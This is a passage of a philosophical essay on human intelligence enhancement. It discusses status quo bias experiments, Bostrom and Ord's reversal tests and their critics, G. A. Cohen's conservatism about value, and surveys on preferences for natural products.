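People who worry about upsetting the body's balance often have in mind the ecological idea of a balance of nature. Most ecologists no longer believe in that balance, at least as a single stable state to which an undisturbed ecosystem returns.

In the early twentieth century, the American botanist Frederic Clements compared a plant community to an organism that grows to maturity and recovers from injury. His critic Henry Gleason thought a forest was just the collection of species that had happened to arrive and were able to live there. Later evidence has mostly favoured Gleason. Pollen in old lake mud shows that as the glaciers retreated from North America, tree species spread north at different speeds, and some grew together in combinations that no longer exist. Animal populations also rise and fall a great deal without human influence, and by 1930 the English ecologist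 Charles Elton had concluded that the balance of nature did not exist.

Ecologists now regard fires, storms, droughts and the arrival of new species as a normal part of how ecosystems work. Trying to prevent them can itself do harm. For much of the twentieth century, American foresters put out every fire they could because they thought this preserved the forest. In many dry forests, dead wood and young trees built up as a result, so later fires burned hotter and did more damage.

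Ecosystems still can't absorb whatever people do to them. Hunters killed most of the sea otters along the Pacific coast of North America for their fur. In many places the sea urchins that otters eat then multiplied and destroyed the kelp forests. A shallow lake may take in fertiliser for years with little visible effect and then turn murky with algae, and reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not make the water clear again. So the speaker at the Otago Institute was right to regret the zeal of the acclimatisation societies. But ecologists can explain these disasters without assuming that nature was in balance beforehand. They find out what eats what, or what feeds the algae, and some of these explanations let them predict which other interventions will be safe.

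The idea of a natural balance fits the human body better than it fits a forest. A healthy body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and blood acidity within narrow limits, and it evolved to do so because people whose bodies failed at this tended to die. Forests do not have offspring that inherit their traits in the same way, so natural selection has had little chance to give them similar controls. A critic who says the intelligence therapy would upset a balance could therefore be making a precise medical claim. Brains, for example, depend on a balance between signals that excite nerve cells and signals that quiet them, and too much excitation can cause seizures. If the therapy worked by making nerve cells more excitable, this would be a good objection, and researchers could test it before giving anyone the therapy.

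## Status quo bias and the reversal tests

Someone who says that the intelligence therapy would upset a natural balance may be unable to say what would go wrong. She may simply prefer things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that this preference explains much of the opposition to enhancement and is often a mistake, which they call status quo bias. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from choices that have nothing to do with biology.

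### Choices that depend on the starting point

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly in business school, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, students had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among four investments. Some read a neutral version, in which the uncle had left only money. Others read that he had put much of it into one of the four investments, and that switching would cost almost nothing in taxes and fees. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each investment.

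| Investment | When the student already held it | Neutral version | When the student already held another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Of the 111 students who already held one of the investments, 37 kept it. About 25 would have if they had chosen in the same proportions as the students with the neutral version. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference in a single question. But across six such questions, 17 of the 24 options were chosen most often when they were the status quo and least often when they were an alternative to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate from all their data that if two options would otherwise split the choices evenly, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59 per cent.

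Two other questions are closer to the enhancement debate because they concern a quantity that can go up or down. In one, students had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They were told what each side needed and how much the town had received in an earlier drought. The earlier allocation influenced their answers but did not determine them. Students who read that the town had received 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, while those who read that it had received 300,000 gave it 200,000.

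The other question was about moving offices. Students whose firm occupied an old building would pay, on average, a premium of about 10 per cent of the newer building's rent to move there. Students whose firm was already in the newer building wanted 22 per cent off to move to the old one. The difference between the buildings was the same in both cases, so the students' answers depended on where they started.

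Nobody had any money at stake in these experiments, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at the health plans of Harvard employees and the pension investments of American academics. They compared people choosing for the first time with people who had already made a choice, and found a substantial status quo bias in both cases.

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how much households in California valued a reliable electricity supply. One group of households had a much more reliable service than the other. Each household chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one it already had. Most preferred to keep their current service, including 60.2 per cent of the households with the reliable service and 58.3 per cent of those with the unreliable one. Only 5.7 per cent of the reliable group preferred the cheaper, less reliable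 service that the other group had, and only 5.8 per cent of the unreliable group preferred the reliable one. Some of this may be sensible, since a family used to power cuts may have bought a gas cooker and torches. But few people choose where to live by the reliability of the electricity, so it would be surprising if each group's needs matched its supply so closely.

It can be rational to prefer what you already have. In another well-known experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although the researchers had handed out the gifts at random. Bostrom and Ord point out that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and that keeping a mug for that reason is not irrational. When a mining project forced a small West German town to move, the townspeople could choose from scores of plans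 for the new town, and they chose one very like the winding layout of the old one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser count this as status quo bias, but the townspeople may have loved their old streets. Some philosophers, including G. A. Cohen and Jacob Nebel, argue that it can be reasonable to prefer a valuable thing because it already exists. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with people who misjudge which outcome would be better for everyone because one of the outcomes is familiar.

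### Replications and causes

In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with two groups of more than 300 Americans, recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks. They published their plans in advance so that they could not change them to suit the results. They found the bias in three of the four questions. It was strongest when people divided a government budget between safer cars and safer roads. The odds of choosing a particular division were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current one as when it was a change. The bias was also fairly clear in a choice between college jobs. The results were weaker for the investment question, where all four investments were most popular as the status quo, but the difference for the two company investments was small enough to be chance.

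The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, had produced a large effect in 1988. Red, for example, attracted 53 per cent of students when it was the status quo and 15 per cent when it was not. In the replication the effect mostly disappeared. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like and can switch without cost or risk, whereas someone who takes a new job cannot be sure of liking it. They also found that the original study was too small to measure its effects precisely, and they advise caution about the claim that the bias is pervasive.

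If their suggestion is right, we should expect the bias to be strong for enhancement. Like the safety budget, enhancement is a public policy issue with uncertain effects, and few people have firm views about it before they hear the arguments. But this is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments judged an enhancement. Xiao and colleagues also could not test their explanation with the data they had.

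Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that preferring the status quo is often rational, because change takes money or effort, its results are uncertain, and an arrangement that has lasted has probably satisfied many people. These reasons explain much everyday caution. They explain the answers to the investment question less well, because it ruled out significant switching costs and gave students the same information about every option.

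Others appeal to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Most changes bring both, so a person who overweights losses will tend to stay put. Bostrom and Ord use an experiment about a disease that would kill 600 people to show how much it matters whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss. When one programme would certainly "save" 200 of them, 72 per cent of respondents preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme meant that 400 would certainly "die", only 22 per cent preferred it.

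A third explanation, called query theory, is that people consider the options one after another and think of more reasons for the one they consider first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order reduced the average effect of a question's wording from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. The studies covered wording effects in general, not just status quo bias, but the result suggests that people might be less biased if they deliberately thought about the unfamiliar option first. *Breaking the Status-Quo*, an experiment with entrepreneurs, found that a short exercise in reflecting on their own thinking made them rely less on the status quo, although earlier research had suggested that such exercises often fail.

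### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks raising everybody's intelligence would have bad consequences, even if the method were safe and cheap. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good to *lower* everybody's intelligence. If she says no, she has to explain why the present level is better than both a little more and a little less. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

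Let *x* be the present level of intelligence and *G*(*x*) the goodness of the consequences of having that level. Someone who rejects a small change *d* in both directions believes that *G*(*x* + *d*) and *G*(*x* − *d*) are both lower than *G*(*x*), and therefore that *x* is a local optimum. Most values of a quantity are not local optima. On a hillside, a step one way usually takes you up and a step the other way takes you down, unless you are at a summit, where both take you down.

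Suppose the present average is 100 and outcomes worsen with the square of the distance from some best level. The table shows how far each level falls short of the best outcome, first if the best level is 110 and then if it is 101.

| Level | Shortfall if the best level is 110 | Shortfall if the best level is 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 225 | 36 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 105 | 25 | 16 |

If the current level is 100 and the best level is 110, five more points would help and five fewer would hurt. Both changes make things worse only if the best level is between 97.5 and 102.5. If we had no idea where the best level was, and thought it equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, the chance that it lay in that band would be 5 per cent. So we need some reason to think it does before concluding that both changes would make things worse.

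The calculation also shows why the test is less conclusive about very large changes, a limit that Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. Moving 20 points up and moving 20 points down would both make things worse if the best level lies between 90 and 110, which has a 20 per cent chance on the same assumption. For moves of 60 points, the chance is 60 per cent. So someone can sensibly reject both doubling and halving something without claiming that the present amount is ideal. For example, most people would decline to have their salt intake doubled or halved, and few of them do so out of status quo bias.

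The test works well on the argument that intelligence is only worth having if other people have less of it. Bostrom and Ord quote the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asks what the status of Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. They also quote a 2005 article by Kean Birch, who argued that if all parents selected intelligent children, nobody would gain an advantage. By the same reasoning, a chemical that lowered everyone's intelligence by five points would do no harm, since nobody would fall behind. Hardly anyone would accept that, because we also need intelligence to cure diseases and repair bridges. Birch (2008) replied in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* with a charge of "economistic ethics", which, whatever its merits, doesn't explain why the chemical would be harmful.

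Bostrom and Ord also infer that if people change their minds after applying the test, their original judgment was biased. This inference is hasty, because people also change their minds when they can't think of a reply to a clever argument. It is safer to treat the test as a demand for reasons, which opponents of enhancement may be able to give. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways they might do so.

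### Four ways to meet the burden

*Evolutionary adaptation* is one reason to think that a quantity is at its best level. If people with slightly larger or smaller hearts had survived better, hearts would by now be larger or smaller, so the ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right. This is the reasoning behind the evolutionary optimality challenge, and it has the same exceptions. Bostrom and Ord think the argument may well hold for the heart but not for intelligence, because modern life demands skills, such as reading contracts, that our ancestors never needed.

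Another reason to reject change in both directions is *transition costs*. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the American one, but the United States might still be sensible not to switch, because switching is expensive. Someone who makes this argument need not claim that the present system is the best. Cleverer children might need new school curricula, more difficult games and perhaps more preschool education if their parents could not keep up with them. But Bostrom and Ord point out that these costs come once, while the benefits are permanent. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. Clever children already grow up with less clever parents, and nobody thinks it would be better if those children were duller.

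The argument from *risk* is more difficult. Suppose an enhancement has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm. On average it does 9 − 5 = 4 units of good. If the possible harm were 100 units, the average would be 9 − 10 = −1, and we should not enhance even though it would probably help. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning but object that the benefits may also be greater than we can foresee. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe might have foreseen some of the dangers, but it could not have foreseen music, literature or jokes. Greater intelligence would also help us with dangers we already face, such as pandemics.

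Greater human intelligence would also help people who design pandemics. Some who worry about this might conclude that a slightly less inventive species would be safer, and they would pass the reversal test by accepting a decrease in intelligence. Others think we have just enough intelligence to contain the weapons we already have, but not enough to invent much worse ones. This gives them a reason to think the present level is a local optimum, though they would need evidence that the balance is so delicate. Military technology changes every decade and average intelligence does not, so it would be odd if the two were perfectly matched now.

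The last argument comes from *person-affecting ethics*, the view that we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no moral reason to create people just because they would have good lives. On this view, selecting a more intelligent embryo does not benefit the child, who would not otherwise have existed. Bostrom and Ord answer that people who already exist might benefit, for example when they are old and a more capable generation looks after them. They add that most people think it would be wrong to select embryos *for* severe intellectual disability, so most people accept some reason to care which child is born.

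The same view favours enhancing adults, because they already exist. Almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to make yourself less intelligent by eating lead paint, and Bostrom and Ord ask why becoming a little more intelligent would not be good for you. A very large enhancement might turn the patient into someone else, which could be bad for the person she used to be. Bostrom and Ord reply, as Goldin does, that growing up also changes people enormously, and nobody thinks it is bad for children. A bioconservative might answer that children are supposed to become adults, but adults are not supposed to become anything else. That answer relies on an idea of natural development, which would need its own defence.

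### Longer lives and taller people

In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, came close to applying the reversal test to its own argument. After describing what might go wrong if people lived much longer, it wondered "whether we have already gone too far in increasing longevity" and added that, if so, perhaps we should reverse some of the past century's gains. In the next paragraph it said that it would not favour this, but it also denied that the present life span was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject, when it should have argued that both longer and shorter lives would be worse than the ones we have.

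The council has a partial defence, because its worries were about *substantially* longer lives. A person could coherently think that the best life span is 95 years, that 85 is a bit short, and that 200 would be far too long. But that view is a reason to welcome a modest extension, such as from 85 to 95.

Height is a case where the status quo seems to be a local optimum. If we made everyone four inches taller, we would have to replace a great many clothes, cars and doorways, and there would be no obvious benefit if everyone grew by the same amount. Making everyone four inches shorter would be just as inconvenient. Bostrom and Ord don't mean the example to be realistic, since people have been growing taller because they eat better, and eating better is worth some inconvenience.

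The height example also shows what a good answer to the test looks like. The present height is best because people have built their world around it, and that reason would hold even if an artificial process had produced it.

### The double reversal test

An opponent of enhancement could still insist that the transition costs and risks are too great, and it is hard to prove otherwise by adding them up. Bostrom and Ord therefore offer a second test, which they call the double reversal test. They begin with a disaster. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later the chemical disappears, and everyone begins to recover. With invented scores, the story goes like this:

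| Stage | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison in the water, no therapy | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poison and therapy together | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Poison gone, therapy still working | 0 | +5 | 105 |

If people do nothing, their average score will rise from 100 to 105. They could prevent this by putting more poison in the water or by having surgery to reduce their intelligence, but both ideas are absurd. Anyone who rejects them seems to accept that 105 is better than 100, and people would also have reached 105 by taking the therapy without any poison. So Bostrom and Ord argue that there is a strong case for taking the therapy now.

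The argument separates two things that people may mean by the status quo, the present score and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two usually go together, so people can defend both at once, but when the poison disappears they have to choose between them.

Bostrom and Ord think this test is stronger than the simple one because it already takes account of the four arguments. School curricula, for example, would have to change when scores rose to 105, whatever the cause. If we still think it would be wrong to keep scores down, we must think the benefits outweigh that disruption. They admit that, unlike in real life, people in the story would already be used to the therapy, but they doubt that this matters much.

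The therapy's track record may matter more than Bostrom and Ord think. By the time the poison disappears, doctors have watched the therapy's effects in millions of people for many years. A cautious person could reasonably keep a therapy with that record even though she would have refused it when it was new. Her caution does not justify every worry about enhancement, since the therapy in the story is safe by stipulation and nobody has yet seen what a society with an average IQ of 105 is like. But the test does not fully account for the argument from risk, at least for real therapies.

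The example also makes it easy to reject the reversal for the wrong reason. Pouring poison into the water supply is horrible, and we might refuse to do it whatever it did to the average score. Bostrom and Ord grant that causing something may differ morally from allowing it, and say they are comparing only consequences. It is hard to be sure that our reaction to the example depends only on consequences. A fairer version would replace the permanent therapy with a harmless daily pill, so that when the poison fades, people can return to 100 by stopping the pills. I suspect most would keep taking them, which supports Bostrom and Ord's conclusion, but stopping no longer seems absurd. In their own height example, they say that people who had taken growth hormone to offset a loss of height might have reason to stop once the cause of the loss had gone.

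Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of such disasters. Each brings a new poison, a new therapy to offset it and, when the poison fades, a further gain of five points. After four rounds the average is 120. They ask at which round people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. It is hard to name one, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. If the best level were 110, the third round would make things worse, and the people deciding might not notice any difference from the second.

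### Who has to give reasons

The tests concern only the consequences of a change. Someone who thinks that parents have no right to design their children can answer that the act could be wrong even if the results were excellent. Bostrom and Ord accept this, but add that many arguments about rights also rely on claims about consequences, which the tests can check.

Bostrom and Ord apply the simple reversal test to the worry about unequal access, but it works only in part. If only the rich could afford the therapy, they ask, would the world be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead? This would make people more equal, but few would welcome it, so anyone who also opposes the therapy has to explain why the current intelligence of the rich is the right level. In a footnote they concede that the argument fails for people in the middle. Take three people whose well-being is 90, 100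 and 110, and measure inequality by adding up the squares of the gaps between them, which gives 100 + 100 + 400 = 600. If the middle person moves to 105, the total is 225 + 25 + 400 = 650, and if she moves to 95 it is 650 again. Her current position is a local optimum for equality, so an egalitarian has a principled reason to dislike a change in either direction, though the benefit of making her better off may outweigh it.

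The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the simple test needs repair. He thinks it is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked a way for opponents of enhancement to meet the burden of proof. He also doubts the lesson of the *Australopithecus* story. More intelligence would probably have given the tribe longer lives, but it isn't clear that they would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial societies today seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. He doesn't expect biotechnology to prevent harm from the extra intelligence by making people less selfish, either.

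These doubts suggest one answer to the test. An opponent could say that less intelligence would leave us unable to run the societies we depend on, while more would mainly give selfish people better tools without making anybody happier. That would be a reason against moving in either direction. But the argument is only as strong as the evidence that greater intelligence has stopped bringing benefits, and longer lives are already a considerable benefit.

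In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, rejects Bostrom and Ord's whole approach. He argues that they offer a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing enhancement. He also accuses them of reversing the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming must produce evidence that the threat is real, he argues, but Bostrom and Ord expect people who are unmoved by a hypothetical technology to prove that they are not biased. He compares this to creationists demanding equal standing for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

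The comparison with creationists is unfair. As Clarke points out, creationists are trying to escape a burden of proof that a great mass of evidence places on them, and no such evidence supports opposition to enhancement. The reversal test also applies only to people who claim that the consequences of enhancement would be bad. Someone who says she doesn't know, or has better things to think about, has nothing to explain. Nordmann is right that this is a respectable position, and that ethicists can waste their attention on remote possibilities. But parents can already buy embryo screening that includes a score for intelligence, so enhancement is a less remote possibility than it was in 2007.

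Nordmann's more interesting objection is to the double reversal test, which he thinks treats a human being as a collection of separate parameters that we could adjust independently. If intelligence is bound up with sympathy, patience and the rest of a person's character, asking for the best level of intelligence may be like asking for the best amount of salt without naming the dish. Bostrom and Ord could reply that *G* measures all the consequences of a change, including its effects on sympathy and patience. That is a fair reply to the logic of the objection, but it doesn't help us estimate *G*. If traits do depend closely on one another, our intuitions about changing just one deserve less trust in both directions.

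Christian Weidemann also criticised the double reversal test, in a 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics and on "status quo and other biases". One of the other biases might be a preference for novelty. Bostrom and Ord mention that their opponents could accuse them of it, and the reversal test doesn't detect it. Someone who favours every new technology will say that more intelligence is good and less is bad, and will pass the test as easily as someone who has thought about it carefully. Detecting this bias would require a different question, such as how much intelligence would be too much.

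Michael Sandel may also pass the reversal test, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. He opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits, and he seems to think they should have less, since he disapproves of the control that ambitious parents already exercise. So whatever is wrong with his view, he isn't just defending the present amount of control. Kahane suggests a harder reversal for him, in which we increase the role of chance by assigning spouses by lottery. Sandel would presumably reject that too. He could reply that marriage without choice would lose much of its value, which is the kind of reason the test requires.

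## Valuing what already exists

An opponent of enhancement could answer the reversal test by saying that the present state, even if it isn't the best one, contains something valuable that we should keep even if we could replace it with something slightly better. Philosophers call this view conservatism about value, and its best-known defence is *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) by G. A. Cohen, a socialist. In his *Editor's Preface* (2012) to a book of Cohen's essays, Michael Otsuka explains that Cohen took up the subject after someone proposed that All Souls, his Oxford college, should accept money from outside.

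### Things and amounts

Suppose an architect offers to replace a town's handsome old library, at no cost, with one everybody agrees would be slightly finer. Many people would turn the offer down. If only the amount of beauty mattered, they would be making a mistake. Cohen thinks they are right, because they value the library itself and not just its beauty. His own example is someone who destroys a fine statue to make a somewhat better one. He thinks anyone who does this happily treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

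Cohen calls this kind of value *particular*. A thing can also have *personal* value because of its special relation to someone. Cohen's favourite pencil eraser had this value for him, although he didn't think it was worth much. His third idea, that we must accept some things as given, is close to Sandel's view. None of these reasons is absolute. The town should accept a library that is far better than the old one, and Cohen held that justice always comes first.

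In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) use Michelangelo to separate the first two kinds of value. If he could have carved an even finer statue, of Eve, only by destroying his *David*, we would want him to keep the *David*. But suppose he carves Eve from spare marble and immediately thinks of something better to make from the same marble. Replacing Eve seems much less objectionable, though she is a particular valuable thing too. The difference seems to be that people have admired *David* throughout its long history. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass points out that people who want only to promote value can accept this by counting historical significance as part of the old library's value, in which case the new library may not be better.

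History doesn't explain every case. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) discusses the biblical story of Job, in which God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as before. By any count Job ends up at least as well off, but he still has reason to wish that he had kept his first family. Nebel's later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), contrasts value with mass. We lose no mass if we replace a three-gram object with another, but people don't contain value in the way that objects contain mass.

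The difference between things and amounts matters for enhancement. People can cherish a library or a child, but an average intelligence score of 100 is an amount, and it is hard to see what it would mean to cherish that.

### Is it rational to favour the status quo?

Nebel accepts that Cohen's view often leads people to prefer something because it is the status quo. For example, if the townspeople had grown up with the finer library, they would refuse to exchange it for the other one. He calls any such tendency "status quo bias," rational or not, and argues that it is sometimes fully rational.

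He doesn't think we have reason to keep something merely because it exists. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. The genie would reverse the road signs, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Parliament seems to have no reason to prefer the left, since the change would destroy nothing worth keeping. The students who kept their imaginary uncle's Treasury bills in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiment had no better reason for their choice.

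According to Nebel, an opponent of raising human intelligence could say that raising or lowering it would damage our existing ways of life, which gives her a reason against both changes even if the present level isn't the best. He thinks this only partly rescues her position, because the benefits of more intelligence may outweigh the loss. The argument also depends on there being a loss, yet average IQ scores have risen over the past few generations, and as Pugh and colleagues note, hardly anyone thinks this was a change for the worse.

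Preferring what one already has may also seem inconsistent. A couple who have adopted Anna would not exchange her for Ben, but if they had adopted Ben, they would not have exchanged him for Anna, so they seem to prefer each child to the other. Nebel's answer draws on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who describe preferences as relative to a starting point. The couple have only one of the two preferences at any one time, so they do not contradict themselves. Nobody could exploit them by charging for a series of exchanges that led back to where they began, because they would refuse the first one.

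This answer may seem to justify too much. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, became a painter and trained herself to prefer painting. Dorsey denies that her new preference shows which life would be better for her. It would be worse to say that a wife whose husband dominates her is better off that way because she has come to prefer it. Nebel replies that the wife has good reasons not to want domination, whatever she is used to. Erin's case is less clear. If she learned that she could still succeed as a dancer, she would have some reason to keep painting, because she would otherwise lose something valuable, but that reason might be very weak.

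### People, traits and the species

Cohen thought his view counted against enhancement. He imagined a man who gradually replaces defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and called this a "ghastly scenario". He also said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they help make human beings the creatures we cherish.

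Whether valuing what already exists counts against enhancement depends on what we are supposed to conserve. If it is the individual person, the intelligence therapy doesn't destroy her, and she keeps her memories and friendships. A wife who hopes her husband will change still wants him, whereas an adulterer may replace one person with another. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man called Charles whose pathological envy is straining his marriage. Anger management classes and psychotherapy have not helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up a trait to keep his marriage, which he values far more. They add that drugs to slow ageing would conserve people, just as masons conserve a building by replacing worn stone.

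Nebel's later version of the view has the same result. He thinks we have reason to preserve a person because preserving her is good *for her*. If she died and a cleverer woman took her place, no benefit to the second woman would make up for what the first had lost. But if we care about what is good for someone, we also have reason to offer her a therapy that would benefit her.

Cohen's view still supports some complaints. A government that forced the therapy on people would be ignoring the value they place on themselves as they are. A very large change might also leave too little of what made a person who she was. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". The college installed electricity without becoming a different place, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would spoil it, even if it were built gradually over fifty years. Pugh and colleagues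 call the acceptable kind of change "organic", and admit that the idea is hard to make precise.

The view is harder to apply to the human species, because humanity in general does not obviously exist in the way a statue does, and future people do not yet exist to be preserved. But some changes would clearly break with human life as we know it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that making sure every newborn was a girl could count as an enhancement. A conservative could object to this even if it led to a better outcome, but giving everyone a better memory would be much less drastic. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) considers whether we may resist radical changes simply because human nature is *ours*, as we may favour our own families. The comparison seems to support only part of the objection, because people who love their families usually want to improve their families'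 prospects.

Other arguments from Cohen's premises favour enhancement. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, argues that we may need enhancement to maintain the values we now live by. Cohen also thought that justice overrides the wish to conserve, and that it requires us to remove inequalities that come from sheer luck. Nobody chooses their genes, so his principles may require enhancing the least talented.

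### The price of keeping things

Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, interprets the view as giving each valuable thing a bonus for existing. On this reading, we should replace the thing only if the gain is larger than its bonus. If every bonus were 10, for example, only a gain of more than 10 would justify a replacement.

| Library | Value without the bonus | Value with the bonus, once it exists |
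|---|---|---|
| Old library | 100 | 110 |
| First design | 105 | 115 |
| Second design | 112 | 122 |

While the old library stands, the town should reject the first design, since 105 is less than 110, and accept the second. But if the town builds the first design by mistake, that library is then worth 115, and the town should not replace it with the second. By then the townspeople have lost 110 and gained 115, so in hindsight they should be glad of a change they should have opposed beforehand.

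Another difficulty is that if we should cherish an existing library, we should presumably also cherish a college that has recently changed for the worse. Nebel imagines All Souls becoming a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely have wanted to change it back, but his principle gives him a reason to keep the label, if it has any value, and no reason to restore the college.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, avoids this problem by basing conservatism on people's attachments, which can outlast the thing and usually fade slowly. He thinks the ability to form attachments is good, because someone who is always looking for improvements is unlikely to be content. This version is easier to defend, but it makes existence much less important because, as Quigley accepts, a woman who has spent years designing her dream house may be attached to it before it exists.

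Nebel argues that the view does not protect bad arrangements, because injustice has no value to conserve, though he warns that people may use the principle to rationalise whatever they are used to. Bader objects that if existing good things get a bonus, existing bad things should perhaps get a penalty. Suppose that something has a value of −100 and a penalty of 10, so it counts as −110. We would then have reason to replace it with something worth −105, which would count as −115 once it existed. We would then have reason to replace that with something worth −110, and after twenty such replacements we would have something worth −200. Cohen could refuse to apply a penalty, but he would have to justify this, perhaps by arguing that hating a particular evil does not commit anyone to accepting a greater one in its place.

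The losses from keeping good things may have no limit either. In the library example the town never gives up more than 10 points for one building, but a town with a thousand buildings could give up nearly 10,000. Even one library could lead to large losses if each new design were 5 points better than the last and could be built only after the one before it. A town that judged each step separately would refuse the first, although the twentieth design would be worth 200 points. Bader complains that Cohen doesn't say how to determine the size of the bonus, so we can't tell when a sacrifice has become too great.

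The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* rejects the whole view, arguing that it turns status quo bias into a theory. If people have this bias, they would find Cohen's examples convincing even if he were wrong. But thinking about the examples does not weaken all of them. Most people stop caring which side they drive on once they think about the traffic genie, whereas thinking about Job does not make his second family seem an adequate replacement.

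O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, offers a cleaner test that compares two possible histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until it is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, and neither history is anybody's status quo, so a preference for the second would support Cohen. But the preference may just reflect loss aversion. Quigley also doubts that such an abstract intuition could explain why people care so much about keeping what they have.

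### Existing and natural

Cohen's view doesn't depend on whether a thing is natural. It covers artefacts such as All Souls and Michelangelo's *David*, but gives no reason to preserve smallpox, which is natural. Cohen also doesn't have to explain why a blind evolutionary process should have produced something especially good. If human beings had evolved to be very different, he could say that we should cherish *that* nature instead.

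Cohen's view would therefore support keeping enhancements once people had built their lives around them. If everyone's great-grandparents had taken the intelligence therapy, a follower of Cohen would have reason to oppose undoing it, whereas someone who values unaltered genes would have reason to want it undone. Vera could make the same argument if a company replaced Theodore with a slightly better chatbot. She could object that she didn't want a better one, even though Theodore is artificial too.

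Cohen's example of the man who replaces his flesh is less clear. We can test whether the horror comes from losing the old parts or from the new ones being artificial by imagining a person born with an artificial body who gradually replaces it with flesh. If Cohen's explanation is right, that change should seem just as ghastly.

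## Experiments and surveys on what people find unnatural

Psychologists have tested the dislike of artificial things more directly, using food and medicine. They tell participants that a natural product and an artificial one are equal in the respects people say they care about, then see who still wants the natural one.

### Identical products

In two studies, one with undergraduates and one with a representative group of American adults, participants showed a substantial preference for natural products, which was stronger for foods than for medicines. They often explained that natural foods were healthier. But when the researchers specified that the natural and non-natural versions were equally healthy foods or equally effective medicines, the great majority of those with a preference kept it, and a majority kept it even when the versions were chemically identical.

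So beliefs about health and effectiveness don't account for all of the preference. The studies give less evidence of how strong it is, because someone choosing between two identical pills loses nothing by taking the natural one, and some participants may have doubted that the pills could really be identical.

Preferring the natural option can be harmful when the options differ. *I trust my immunity more than your vaccines* found that a tendency to accept appeals to nature strongly predicted questionable health behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic.

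Some of the preference for natural things comes from factual beliefs that new information can change. Scott, Rozin and Small, in *Consumers prefer “natural” more for preventatives than for curatives*, found that people prefer natural products more strongly when trying to prevent a problem than when trying to cure one. They suggest that people assume natural products are safer but weaker, and care more about safety in prevention and more about strength in cure. When the researchers described the natural products as riskier and stronger, the pattern reversed. Enhancement is also given to people who are well, so if the same pattern holds, naturalness should matter more to people there than in the treatment of disease.

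### People who say nothing would change their minds

Psychologists have argued since 2016 about whether opponents of genetically modified food care about its consequences at all. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed 859 Americans. Of the 803 who gave consistent answers, 64 per cent opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and 71 per cent of these opponents agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Scott et al. call the opponents who agreed "absolutists".

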